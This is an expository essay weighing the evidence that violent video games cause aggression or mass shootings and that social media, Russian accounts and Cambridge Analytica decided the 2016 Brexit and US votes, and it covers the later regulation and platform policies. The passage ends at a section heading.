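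Surveys come closer to ordinary life. Researchers ask young people what they play and how they behave, then express the link as a correlation (r), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the data behind one of Anderson's reviews and found a correlation of 0.21 across 37 surveys of 29,113 people. Correcting for unpublished results hardly changed it, which makes it one of the better pieces of evidence for Anderson's side.

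In most surveys of violent games and aggression, teenagers report both their own gaming and their own aggression, and some exaggerate all their answers for fun. Boys play more violent games than girls and also get into more fights, and aggressive children may seek such games out.

Przybylski and Weinstein tried to remove some of these problems with a registered report, a study whose methods and analysis reviewers approve before anyone knows the results. They recruited 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, each with a parent or other carer. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month and said how long they played them. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up each game's official European rating, and about two in three of the 1,596 games named had a violence label. The carers, answering separately, rated behaviour such as fighting and bullying.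 The teenagers played violent games for about two hours a day on average, and carers did not rate those who played more as more aggressive.

This is good evidence against a correlation of 0.2, because 443 teenagers would have been enough for a 99% chance of detecting one, and the study had 1,004. It is much weaker evidence against a tiny correlation such as 0.06, which a sample of 1,004 has only about an even chance of detecting. A survey taken once also cannot show whether games change people over the years.

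To test whether violent games make young people more aggressive, researchers have to follow the same people over time and allow for how aggressive they were at the start. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, combined 28 such samples, with about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of 0.059 between violent game play and later aggression. An earlier analysis by Prescott and colleagues found 0.078. If a correlation of 0.059 holds, about 52 of every 100 teenagers in the half that plays violent games more would fall in the more aggressive half, compared with 48 of every 100 lighter players.

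| Evidence | Sample | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys taken once, as reanalysed by Hilgard and colleagues | 29,113 people | 0.21 |
| Long-term studies, Prescott and colleagues | not comparable | 0.078 |
| Long-term studies, Drummond and colleagues | about 21,000 | 0.059 |
| Those long-term studies with the most good practices | part of the 21,000 | 0.012 |
| Przybylski and Weinstein's registered report | 1,004 and their carers | none detected |

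The two teams barely disagree about the size of the long-term relationship. Prescott and colleagues considered it meaningful, but Drummond and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter, partly because poor methods alone could produce a result that small. They admit that this threshold is debatable, since one reviewer of their paper wanted it at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2.

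They also found that studies that followed more good practices, such as using standard measures of aggression and independent ratings of the games, reported weaker links. The correlation in the best studies was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero, although this comparison was exploratory. The average correlation was 0.114 in studies whose introductions cited no opposing evidence and 0.032 in the rest. Longer studies found slightly smaller effects than shorter ones, whereas one would expect larger effects if harm built up over years of play.

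Researchers who link violent games to aggression have kept publishing. In *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, Greitemeyer (2019) tested whether aggression spreads from players to the people around them. He asked 2,502 American adults about their own aggression and gaming and that of three people close to them. Six months later, 980 of them answered again. People whose friends played more violent games at the start reported slightly more aggression at the end, after he controlled for their earlier aggression.

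Greitemeyer takes this as support for the general aggression model, but in the same analysis, participants' own play did not reliably predict their later aggression, and the estimate was slightly negative. It would be odd if a friend's games affected people more than their own. Participants also supplied the information about their friends, and they may have assumed that an aggressive friend plays violent games.

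Researchers on both sides have a stake in the debate. Christopher Ferguson, who worked on the 28-sample analysis, chaired the committee that wrote the Division 46 statement, and Przybylski was a member. Anderson and Bushman's studies test a theory they developed themselves. That is a good reason to give extra weight to studies whose authors committed to their analysis in advance, most of which have found no link.

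### From shoving to shooting

In 2013 the APA set up a task force to review research on violent video games. Its members examined four earlier syntheses, which covered more than 150 reports, and then the newer literature up to 2013. *Council takes action on diverse priorities* (Monitor on Psychology, 2015) reports that the task force found a consistent relation between violent games and aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and called the games one risk factor among many. It found insufficient evidence that the link extended to criminal violence or delinquency. The APA adopted a resolution on that basis in August 2015 and urged the industry to improve its ratings.

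Ferguson and two colleagues later reanalysed the task force's work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, they objected that the task force had left out most existing studies and ignored differences in their quality. Politicians and journalists cited the resolution as proof that games cause mass shootings, although the task force had expressly declined to make that claim.

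The APA revised its resolution on violent video games in 2020. It still reported a small, reliable association between the games and outcomes "such as yelling and pushing", but warned against using that association to explain mass shootings. The APA's president, Sandra Shullman, said that blaming games "draws attention away from other factors", especially a history of violence.

Readers then made the opposite mistake. Thierer's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (Technology Liberation Front, 2020) described the APA as "slowly reversing course", although the APA had already called the evidence on criminal violence insufficient in 2015. GamesIndustry.biz reported that the APA had reaffirmed its position that there is "no causal link", but the resolution says that there is insufficient evidence to support one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We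 Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) rightly criticizes this misreading.

Research linking video games to aggression does not show that they cause shootings. Most of the studies measured other behavior, such as noise blasts, gossip, pushing and quarrelling. Even Bushman, who thinks games do harm, told Kovac that they are not the most important risk factor for aggression, and he ranked provocation far above them.

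Violent games are also very common, and mass shootings are very rare. The Institute of Medicine cites a survey in which 97% of American children played video games, and two-thirds of them played games that might include violence. At that rate, about two in three teenage killers would have played such games even if the games had no link to killing. The institute's committee also counted 78 mass shootings in the three decades from 1983, which killed 547 people, or about 18 a year. Guns killed roughly 30,000 people a year in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

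The rarity of mass shootings is also a problem for sceptics. If playing violent games doubled a teenager's risk of committing a mass shooting, which nobody has shown, a survey of 1,004 British teenagers could not detect it, because the sample would almost certainly contain no future killer. A correlation between games and playground fights would not reveal the effect either. The research on aggression therefore does not support the claim about shootings and cannot refute it, and the burden of proof falls on those who make the claim.

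Ferguson points out to Kovac that Americans play more violent games than ever while committing less violent crime. The violent crime rate fell by 49% between 1993 and 2022, and the murder rate in 2025 was 4.1 per 100,000 people, the same as in 1955. Bushman replies that crime would have fallen further without the games. No one can disprove this, because so much else changed over the same years, but the fall does rule out the generation of killers that some people predicted in the 1990s.

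The New York University centre suggests that people may have been wrong about how games could contribute to shootings. In a survey it commissioned, 51% of multiplayer gamers had come across extremist statements in games during the previous year, such as the claim that a particular ethnicity should be eliminated. Several young men who committed mass shootings were devoted players and modelled the look of their attacks on games. If games contribute to a few shootings, recruitment and encouragement by other players seem a more plausible route than imitation of the action on screen. A ban on selling bloody games to minors would do nothing about such recruitment or encouragement. The evidence is still a pattern of cases with no comparison group, and the centre says it does not want to revive a moral panic.

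### Whose shootings people blame on games

In an experiment reported in *He does not look like video games made him do it* (Markey, Ivory and colleagues, 2020), 169 participants read a mock news story about a school shooting with either a White or a Black shooter. They were more likely to blame video games when the shooter was White. The shooter's race should make no difference if people blamed games because of what the killers played.

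Markey and colleagues then examined 204,796 news stories about 204 mass shootings in the United States. Stories about school shootings were 8.35 times as likely to discuss video games if the shooter was White. They think that people who associate violent crime with racial minorities look for an outside explanation, such as video games, when a White boy kills his classmates.

The news figure measures attention more than blame, because a story that discusses games may be arguing that they had nothing to do with the shooting. White school shooters may also have played such games more often, but differences in play cannot explain the experiment's result. Blame seems to depend partly on which killers the public finds hard to understand, which is unrelated to what games do.

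The release of *Grand Theft Auto VI* on 19 November 2026 brought the accusation back in a milder form. Mesa reports that a retired police inspector, speaking on Fox News, compared letting children have the game to giving them a gun before they understand what it can do. TMZ's *'Grand Theft Auto VI' Critic Warns* (2026) reported that a long-standing opponent feared the game could lead to the next massacre. In VGC's *Republican Congressman says you're a 'bad parent'* (2026), Congressman Tim Burchett said that the game desensitises children to violence and directed his criticism at the parents who let them play it.

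Other politicians were relaxed about it. In GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 won't make kids violent, UK Conservative Party leader thinks*, the head of Britain's Conservatives recalled playing *Mortal Kombat* without hitting anybody. Kocurek told Mesa that journalists had asked her only about violence when the previous game came out in 2013, and now wanted to know why people were taking the day off work. Under Orben's cycle, the explanation would be that the public has moved on to a newer worry. That is probably part of the explanation, but the average American player is now 36, and many parents and reporters grew up with these games.

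### Did the money move?

In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. A week later Wayne LaPierre, who ran the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, named *Grand Theft Auto* and *Mortal Kombat* among the causes of such killings. As part of a plan against gun violence announced on 16 January 2013, President Obama ordered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, to identify the most pressing research questions.

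For a national agenda on gun research, the CDC asked the Institute of Medicine for research questions in five areas: the characteristics of firearm violence, risk and protective factors, interventions, gun safety technology, and the influence of video games and other media. The institute's committee found that nobody had established a direct relationship between media violence and real firearm violence. The evidence therefore did not justify including games, and public blame is the obvious explanation for why they were included.

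Yet the committee proposed only one research question in the fifth area, about how exposure to media violence relates to real violence. It mainly wanted researchers to reanalyse existing long-term studies, which costs little.

The "other media" part of the heading also covered a risk with better evidence. Suicide attempts rise after heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and the committee considered the relationship between such stories and imitation clear. Suicides made up 61% of American gun deaths between 2000 and 2010, so concern about games had, more or less by accident, brought a media effect relevant to most of the deaths onto the agenda.

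Obama asked Congress for $10 million for CDC research on gun violence, including research on video games, but Congress did not provide it. Research on guns had stalled long before. In the mid-1990s, the NRA and its allies objected to several federally funded papers on firearms and lobbied to end the funding. Congress responded in 1996 with the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control".

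As Jacobson (2024) explains in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is wrong about a ban on NIH research*, these words did not forbid research. Officials treated them as a ban because nobody wanted to risk funding a study that Congress might count as advocacy. In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. In 2018 it clarified that the agencies could study gun violence, and from 2020 it gave the CDC and the NIH a shared $25 million.

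The dates don't fit a simple story in which blaming video games redirected research. The freeze on federal gun violence research began three years before Columbine and resulted from a dispute over gun control. It also ended while politicians were loudly blaming games. In March 2018, after a shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, President Trump held a White House meeting on violent games, and Congress clarified the same month that the CDC could study gun violence. In August 2019, after two more mass shootings, he condemned "gruesome and grisly video games", and Congress approved $25 million for gun violence research that December.

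By blaming video games after the Newtown shooting, LaPierre gave politicians something other than guns to talk about, which may have made it easier for them to leave the research freeze in place. He certainly had a motive to change the subject. But the freeze lasted through years when games were barely in the news, and nobody has identified a vote whose outcome depended on them.

If research effort was lost, it was more likely lost in psychology. Researchers ran more than a hundred experiments on violent games, but the chairman of the APA task force noted that there was little research on whether games lead to criminal violence. The Institute of Medicine likewise observed that in more than fifty years, researchers studying media in general had rarely looked at shootings.

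Some of this was unavoidable, since no ethics board will approve an experiment in which people might shoot each other. The psychologists who studied games also might not have studied guns otherwise. The freeze in federal funding for gun research could even have led researchers interested in violence to study games as a safer subject. That is a guess, and testing it would mean tracing who applied for which grants after 1996.

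The most direct attempt to steer research came in September 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the NIH, said the agency was examining psychiatric drugs, video games and social media as possible connections to mass shootings (Barajas and Desjardins, 2025, *Kennedy says NIH is studying possible causes of U.S. gun violence*). The NIH had previously named poverty, structural racism and access to guns among the factors. As a presidential candidate in April 2024, Kennedy had also claimed that Congress prohibited the NIH from researching the cause of mass shootings, although the grants had resumed four years earlier.

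His announcement did not include a budget, so its effect on other research is unknown. Taking money from the firearm studies that Congress began funding in 2020 would distort research priorities. A few extra game studies with separate funding would at worst be wasteful, and they might fill the gap the APA task force complained about if they followed people who had committed violence.

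## Did social media decide the votes of 2016?

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by 51.9% to 48.1%. That November Donald Trump won the American presidency, although Hillary Clinton received more votes nationwide. Most commentators had expected the opposite results, and many soon blamed social media. Over the next few years they made four main claims.

- False news stories won the election for Trump. Writers in the *Guardian*, *New York* magazine and the *Washington Post* raised this within ten days of the vote. One of them had interviewed Paul Horner, who made money from hoaxes and thought he had put Trump in the White House. The main evidence came from BuzzFeed, which reported that Facebook users had shared the most popular false stories more than the most popular real ones.
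- Russian accounts posing as Americans won it for him. Congress held hearings on this in 2017, and Facebook testified that Russian posts could have reached 126 million of its users.
- Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, won votes by fitting advertisements to people's personalities. The company said so when it was selling its services. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told newspapers much the same in 2018, as a warning. The evidence was that the company had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge.
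- Social media feeds pushed people towards extreme views. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* in 2018 that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", partly because of what it had recommended to her. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a broader case in *The Atlantic* in 2022, pointing out that political division had grown along with social media.

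### False stories

Commentators were right that there were many false stories and that most favoured Trump. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, collected 156 election stories that fact-checkers had rated false in the three months before the vote. Facebook users shared the 115 pro-Trump stories 30 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times.

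Share counts don't measure how many people read a story, so the two economists estimated readership in three ways. If each share led to about 20 visits, which is at the high end of published figures, the average American adult read about three of the stories. Known fake news sites received 159 million visits in the month of the election, or 0.64 per adult. The third estimate came from a survey of 1,200 people about whether they remembered particular headlines. About 15% recalled a typical false headline, but about 14% also "recalled" false headlines that the economists had made up for the survey. Allcott and Gentzkow treated the difference as real memory and estimated that the average adult saw and remembered 1.14 false stories.

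To estimate the effect on votes, "Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election" used a finding that one more television advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a false story was as persuasive as an advertisement, the effect was a few hundredths of a point. Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and Trump's largest margin in the three was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. By this rough estimate, one remembered story would have had to be as persuasive as thirty to forty advertisements to close that gap.

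A few false stories may have been powerful enough to change votes. More than a million people shared a story that the Pope had endorsed Trump, a far more surprising claim than any in an ordinary advertisement. People may also have absorbed headlines without clicking on them. But only about half of those who remembered a false story believed it, and many readers already supported the candidate it favoured. Allcott and Gentzkow declined to say whether false news decided the election.

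The average also hides how unevenly people encountered these stories. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to registered voters and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Those most involved were older, conservative and already highly engaged with political news, so they were probably the voters least likely to be wavering between Trump and Clinton.

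Both teams used a narrow definition of fake news. Allcott and Gentzkow left out false statements by politicians and reports that were slanted but not invented. Someone who thinks voters were badly misled in 2016 could therefore accept all these numbers and blame politicians and television instead.

### Russian accounts

There is no serious doubt that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran social media accounts that impersonated Americans, or that it did so to help Trump. But the figure of 126 million counts everyone who might have seen at least one post over two years. In the attributable fraction, it is an estimate of p, the share of people exposed, and gives no information about the relative risk. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites the far less publicised figure that Russian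 posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in Facebook's news feed, or one item in 25,000.

The best study of whether the posts changed anyone's mind is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). It used a panel of 1,496 Americans whom the polling company YouGov questioned in April 2016, again just before the election, and afterwards about how they had voted. The respondents had shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion posts from accounts the respondents followed and pick out the ones that Twitter later identified as Russian.

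In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. This average is misleading because 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures and the typical respondent had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

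The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and how people voted, how far apart they thought the two candidates were, or their positions on eight issues, including the border wall. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

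The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, so the study cannot quite rule out a decisive effect among Twitter users. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, a 0.78-point rise among users would be about 0.16 points across the electorate, too small to have changed the result in Wisconsin.

People choose whom to follow, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers also could not tell which posts respondents looked at, and the study did not cover Facebook or Instagram.

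Russia's military intelligence service also stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published them before the vote. A study of social media posts would miss the effect of these leaks. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in her 2018 book *Cyberwar* that the stolen emails mattered because journalists reported on them so heavily. If Russia changed votes at all, it more plausibly did so through this coverage than through its posts, because the coverage reached people who never used Twitter, but the effect of the coverage is also much harder to measure.

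Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly in 2016 may have made people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. The evidence for this is thin, but if it is right, exaggerating the campaign's influence helped Russia weaken trust in American elections.

### Cambridge Analytica

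Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app that gave people a personality quiz and recorded which pages they had "liked". About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the app gathered information on up to 87 million people. Kogan worked out which likes went with which personality traits among the quiz takers, then used their friends' likes to predict the friends' personalities.

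In June 2014 his company agreed to sell the results to SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's parent, which eventually received data on about 30 million American voters. SCL used names, dates of birth and locations to match these people to voter files and to consumer records it had bought. It used the combined data to predict traits such as party loyalty and to find groups of similar people who might be worth targeting with ads.

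The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data in its investigation of Cambridge Analytica. In a letter to Parliament, it reported that the company mostly used standard, freely available software (ICO, 2020). The company's models had some success with the people whose data it had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Its staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public. The company advertised that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration.

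The ICO suspected that the 2016 presidential campaign had used some of Kogan's data, but it could not establish whether any particular advertisement relied on that data. As a data protection regulator, the ICO also did not test whether the advertisements changed votes.

Field experiments on other campaigns give some idea of what to expect. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare them with voters it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 of these experiments with nine new ones. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact early in the year sometimes worked, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign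 spent heavily on finding voters who might care.

Cambridge Analytica claimed to have a cheap way of finding persuadable voters, and the ICO's findings make that hard to believe. Still, Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on online advertising than on letters, phone calls and doorstep visits. They also measured persuasion rather than turnout, and a campaign can win by getting its own supporters to vote or by discouraging its opponent's supporters from voting.

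#### The Brexit referendum

Kalla and Broockman did find meaningful effects in ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Their evidence is American, but it means that the average effect of zero is not a good reason to dismiss the idea that online advertising mattered in the Brexit referendum.

But Cambridge Analytica is the wrong company to blame for that. The ICO concluded that no one could have used Kogan's data in the referendum, because the data SCL received concerned American voters. The company's only work for the Leave side was a limited analysis of UK Independence Party membership data for the group Leave.EU. Byline Times (2020) complained that newspapers and Brexit supporters had treated the ICO's letter as clearing everybody, when it was a limited reply to questions from a parliamentary committee. It added that informed critics had never accused Cambridge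 Analytica of working with the Leave campaigns.

The official Leave campaign, Vote Leave, used AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had built software for SCL. AggregateIQ used Facebook's ordinary tools, including "lookalike audiences", which are users Facebook selects because they resemble people on a list the advertiser supplies. Almost two in every hundred voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. That would be a large effect for advertising, but no one ran an experiment on these advertisements, so their effect is unknown.

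The misuse of data harmed people even if the advertisements persuaded nobody, because tens of millions lost control of their personal information. Alexander Nix, who ran SCL Elections, certified to Facebook in April 2017 that the company had destroyed Kogan's data, around the time his employees were still deleting copies. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and Nix was barred from running a company for seven years.

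### Feeds and extremism

Most research on YouTube doesn't support the idea that its recommendations turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. Budak and colleagues review several studies. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels, and these viewers tended to have already expressed high levels of sexism and racial resentment. Only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from such channels. Many viewers arrived through links on other websites. In another study, bots that started from real people's viewing histories and then followed the recommendations saw less partisan material than those people did.

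Much of this evidence was collected after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 in response to criticism. Tufekci was writing in 2018, so a study that found no problem in late 2020 could mean that she was wrong or that YouTube had since fixed the problem she described.

#### The 2020 experiments at Meta

To find out how a feed affects its users, researchers have to change it for some of them and not for others. Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let 17 outside academics run such experiments with its own staff. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results, including those of the four experiments below.

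| Change | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of Facebook's ranking | 3 months | Much less time on the site; no significant change in polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Less political news; no significant change in polarisation |
| About a third less content from like-minded friends, groups and pages | 3 months | No measurable change in eight political attitudes |
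| No access to Facebook or Instagram | 6 weeks | Less political activity online; no significant change in polarisation |

The last experiment came closest to the question of votes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that leaving Facebook may have reduced people's votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. The result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to describe the four experiments as proof that Facebook had no effect.

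Michael Wagner, an academic the project had asked to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper on the newest-first experiment did not report 63 emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's feed around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. The experiment had found about 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate set of Facebook data that untrustworthy content's share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Much of the apparent benefit of ranking may therefore have come from temporary measures.

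Their estimate is rough, because they defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates only partly overlap. It most weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It also weakens the finding on polarisation, though less directly. The experiment compared a newest-first feed with an unusually cautious ranked feed, so it could have missed harm from the ordinary ranking.

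#### Experiments on X

More recent experiments have found effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. People who moved in the other direction changed very little.

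The reason seems to be that the ranked feed gave more prominence to conservative posts and less to traditional news organisations. Users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the researchers turned the ranking off. This may explain why the newest-first experiment at Meta found no effect. Its participants had been using ranked feeds for years, so the ranking could already have shaped their opinions and the accounts they followed.

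We cannot tell from the results on X what Facebook did in 2016. Elon Musk bought X in 2022, and its ranking in 2023 was specific to that platform. People already using the chronological feed had probably chosen it, so they may not be typical. The researchers also found no change in which party people identified with.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X, run without the company's help. During the 2024 campaign, the researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. According to Northeastern Global News, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people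 who saw more felt about two points colder. So a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly, but the change was small, and it is unclear how long it would last or whether it would affect anybody's vote.

### What these studies could not detect

None of these studies could reliably detect a shift large enough to decide a close election. Suppose researchers wanted to detect a change of 0.77 points in a candidate's vote share, as large as Trump's margin in Wisconsin. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

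n = 2 × s(1 − s) × 7.85 / d²

Here s is the candidate's share of the vote, about 0.5, d is the shift, 0.0077, and 7.85 follows from the two percentages. A study would need about 66,000 people in each group. Asking people beforehand how they mean to vote reduces that number considerably, because most of them never change their minds. Even so, 1,496 people is a small panel for detecting a shift of this size.

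Slow effects are another gap in the evidence. The longest Meta experiment lasted three months, but people have used Facebook for many years. If feeds make people a little more hostile each year, an experiment that short would probably not detect it.

Experiments that compare individuals also miss any effect that reaches both groups. If a false story starts on Facebook and ends up on television, people whose feeds the researchers changed will hear it along with everyone else. If politicians become more extreme because that gets attention online, both groups are exposed to that too. Budak and colleagues accept that social media may have changed how news organisations behave, and they doubt that anyone will ever be able to estimate its effect on society as a whole.

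"Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation", a commentary in *Nature*, concludes that exposure to false and extreme content is low on average and concentrated among a small fringe who look for it. Researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" and mentions another *Nature* commentary, which argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Researchers disagree partly about what to count, since a few thousand people who come to believe in violence would hardly affect an average.

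Budak and colleagues also argue that the focus on mass persuasion diverted attention from worse problems, such as the extremist fringe, politicians and broadcasters who spread falsehoods, and countries outside the West. They do not measure that diversion, but they report that Facebook spent 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content. It spent only 13% of that time on content from outside the United States, although most of its users live in other countries. No one has shown that the anger over 2016 caused this imbalance, and Facebook might have neglected those countries anyway.

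## What did the blame for 2016 change in law, company practice and research?

Most studies that tested the claims about 2016 came out years after governments and companies had acted on them. The Information Commissioner's Office reported on Cambridge Analytica in 2020, and the best study of Russian posts appeared in 2023. By then Facebook had paid the largest privacy penalty on record and closed off much of the data researchers needed to check claims about the company.

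### Penalties and advertising rules

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, two months before the Brexit vote, so the law cannot have been a result of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It looks like one because it took effect on 25 May 2018, about ten weeks after newspapers published Christopher Wylie's account of the company.

The scandal led Facebook to agree in July 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The FTC (2019) said this was almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty in the world. It was about a month of Facebook's revenue.

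The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about privacy. A 2012 FTC order barred Facebook from misleading users about who could get their information. At the time, Facebook's main privacy page carried a notice that apps used by a person's friends could also collect that person's data. The FTC alleged that Facebook removed the notice four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop, but it gave developers with existing apps another year, and according to the FTC some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

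The FTC's case against Facebook did not depend on whether Cambridge Analytica had changed any votes, but the belief that it had probably explains why the FTC acted when it did. The *Guardian* had reported in December 2015 that the company was using Facebook data to help Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, and little happened. After Wylie's claims, the FTC confirmed within two weeks that it was investigating. An exaggerated story about votes had drawn attention to a real privacy offence, and the settlement addressed that offence by requiring an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and closer control of outside apps for 20 years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak.

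Congress did much less. In October 2017, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the disclosure rules for political advertising on television, radio and in print to online ads. AdExchanger's *Senators Crack Down On Facebook And Other Platforms* attributed the bill to the revelations of Russian meddling. When the bill was reintroduced in May 2019, Roll Call (2019) quoted Klobuchar's hope of preventing such interference "from ever happening again". Another version went to a Senate committee in February 2023, and ProPublica's *Honest Ads Act* (2023) lists no action after that.

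The bill would have missed most of what Russia did. The Internet Research Agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook ads, which reached roughly 10 million people. The better-known figure of 126 million people refers to unpaid posts, which the bill did not cover. Facebook also adopted much of what the bill proposed without a law. According to Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), since 2018 the company has checked political advertisers' identities, labelled their ads with the payer's name, and kept the ads in a public library.

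The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act also covers illegal goods, the protection of children and much else, so the events of 2016 account for only part of it.

Concerns arising from 2016 help explain the EU's regulation on political advertising. *Google quits political ads in the EU*, a comment by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks such ads, connects the regulation to public concern about their misuse since 2016. Platforms have to disclose an ad's sponsor, the election or issue it concerns, the sum paid and the method of targeting (Digital Watch, *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*). Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and Meta made a similar announcement on 25 July 2025 (PPC Land, 2025).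 The regulation applied from 10 October 2025, and Meta ran its last political ads in the EU that month.

In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Google vice president Annette Kroeber-Riel (2024) objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably, that nobody had complete data on local elections in 27 countries, and that key guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. She added that cheap digital ads are particularly useful to small campaigns. Google has an interest in making regulation look unworkable, but the outcome is odd. The EU wanted Europeans to see who was paying for political ads, and two of the largest sellers now carry none. But if online ads persuade as few voters as the field experiments on other kinds of campaigning suggest, small parties cannot have lost many votes by giving them up.

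### Moderators and fact-checkers

Facebook began paying outside organisations to check facts in December 2016, a month after the election. In late 2017 it said about 10,000 people worked on safety and security, and it promised to double that number within about a year. By 2021 it claimed to have 40,000 people doing this work and to have spent $13 billion on it since 2016. These totals include work on terrorism and images of child abuse, so they don't show how much of the growth came from worry about elections.

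Facebook also began searching for covert accounts, and Meta reported removing more than 200 networks of them between 2017 and 2022. This is probably the most useful result of the blame for 2016, because it is worth knowing when a government is secretly posing as ordinary citizens, even if hardly anyone changes their vote because of it.

The methods were useful outside American politics too. In August 2018 Facebook removed pages that looked like independent news and opinion but secretly pushed the messages of Myanmar's army. A year earlier, the army had begun driving hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Facebook's neglect of Myanmar began well before anyone blamed the company for an election, since in early 2015 it had only two people reviewing posts in Burmese. Preoccupation with Russia and the United States could therefore explain at most part of its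 slow response.

Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States lasted just over eight years. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace the fact-checkers there with notes written by users, and Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The programme began just after Trump's first election victory and ended just after his second, which suggests that politics influenced both decisions more than evidence about whether fact-checks work.

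### Closing the data

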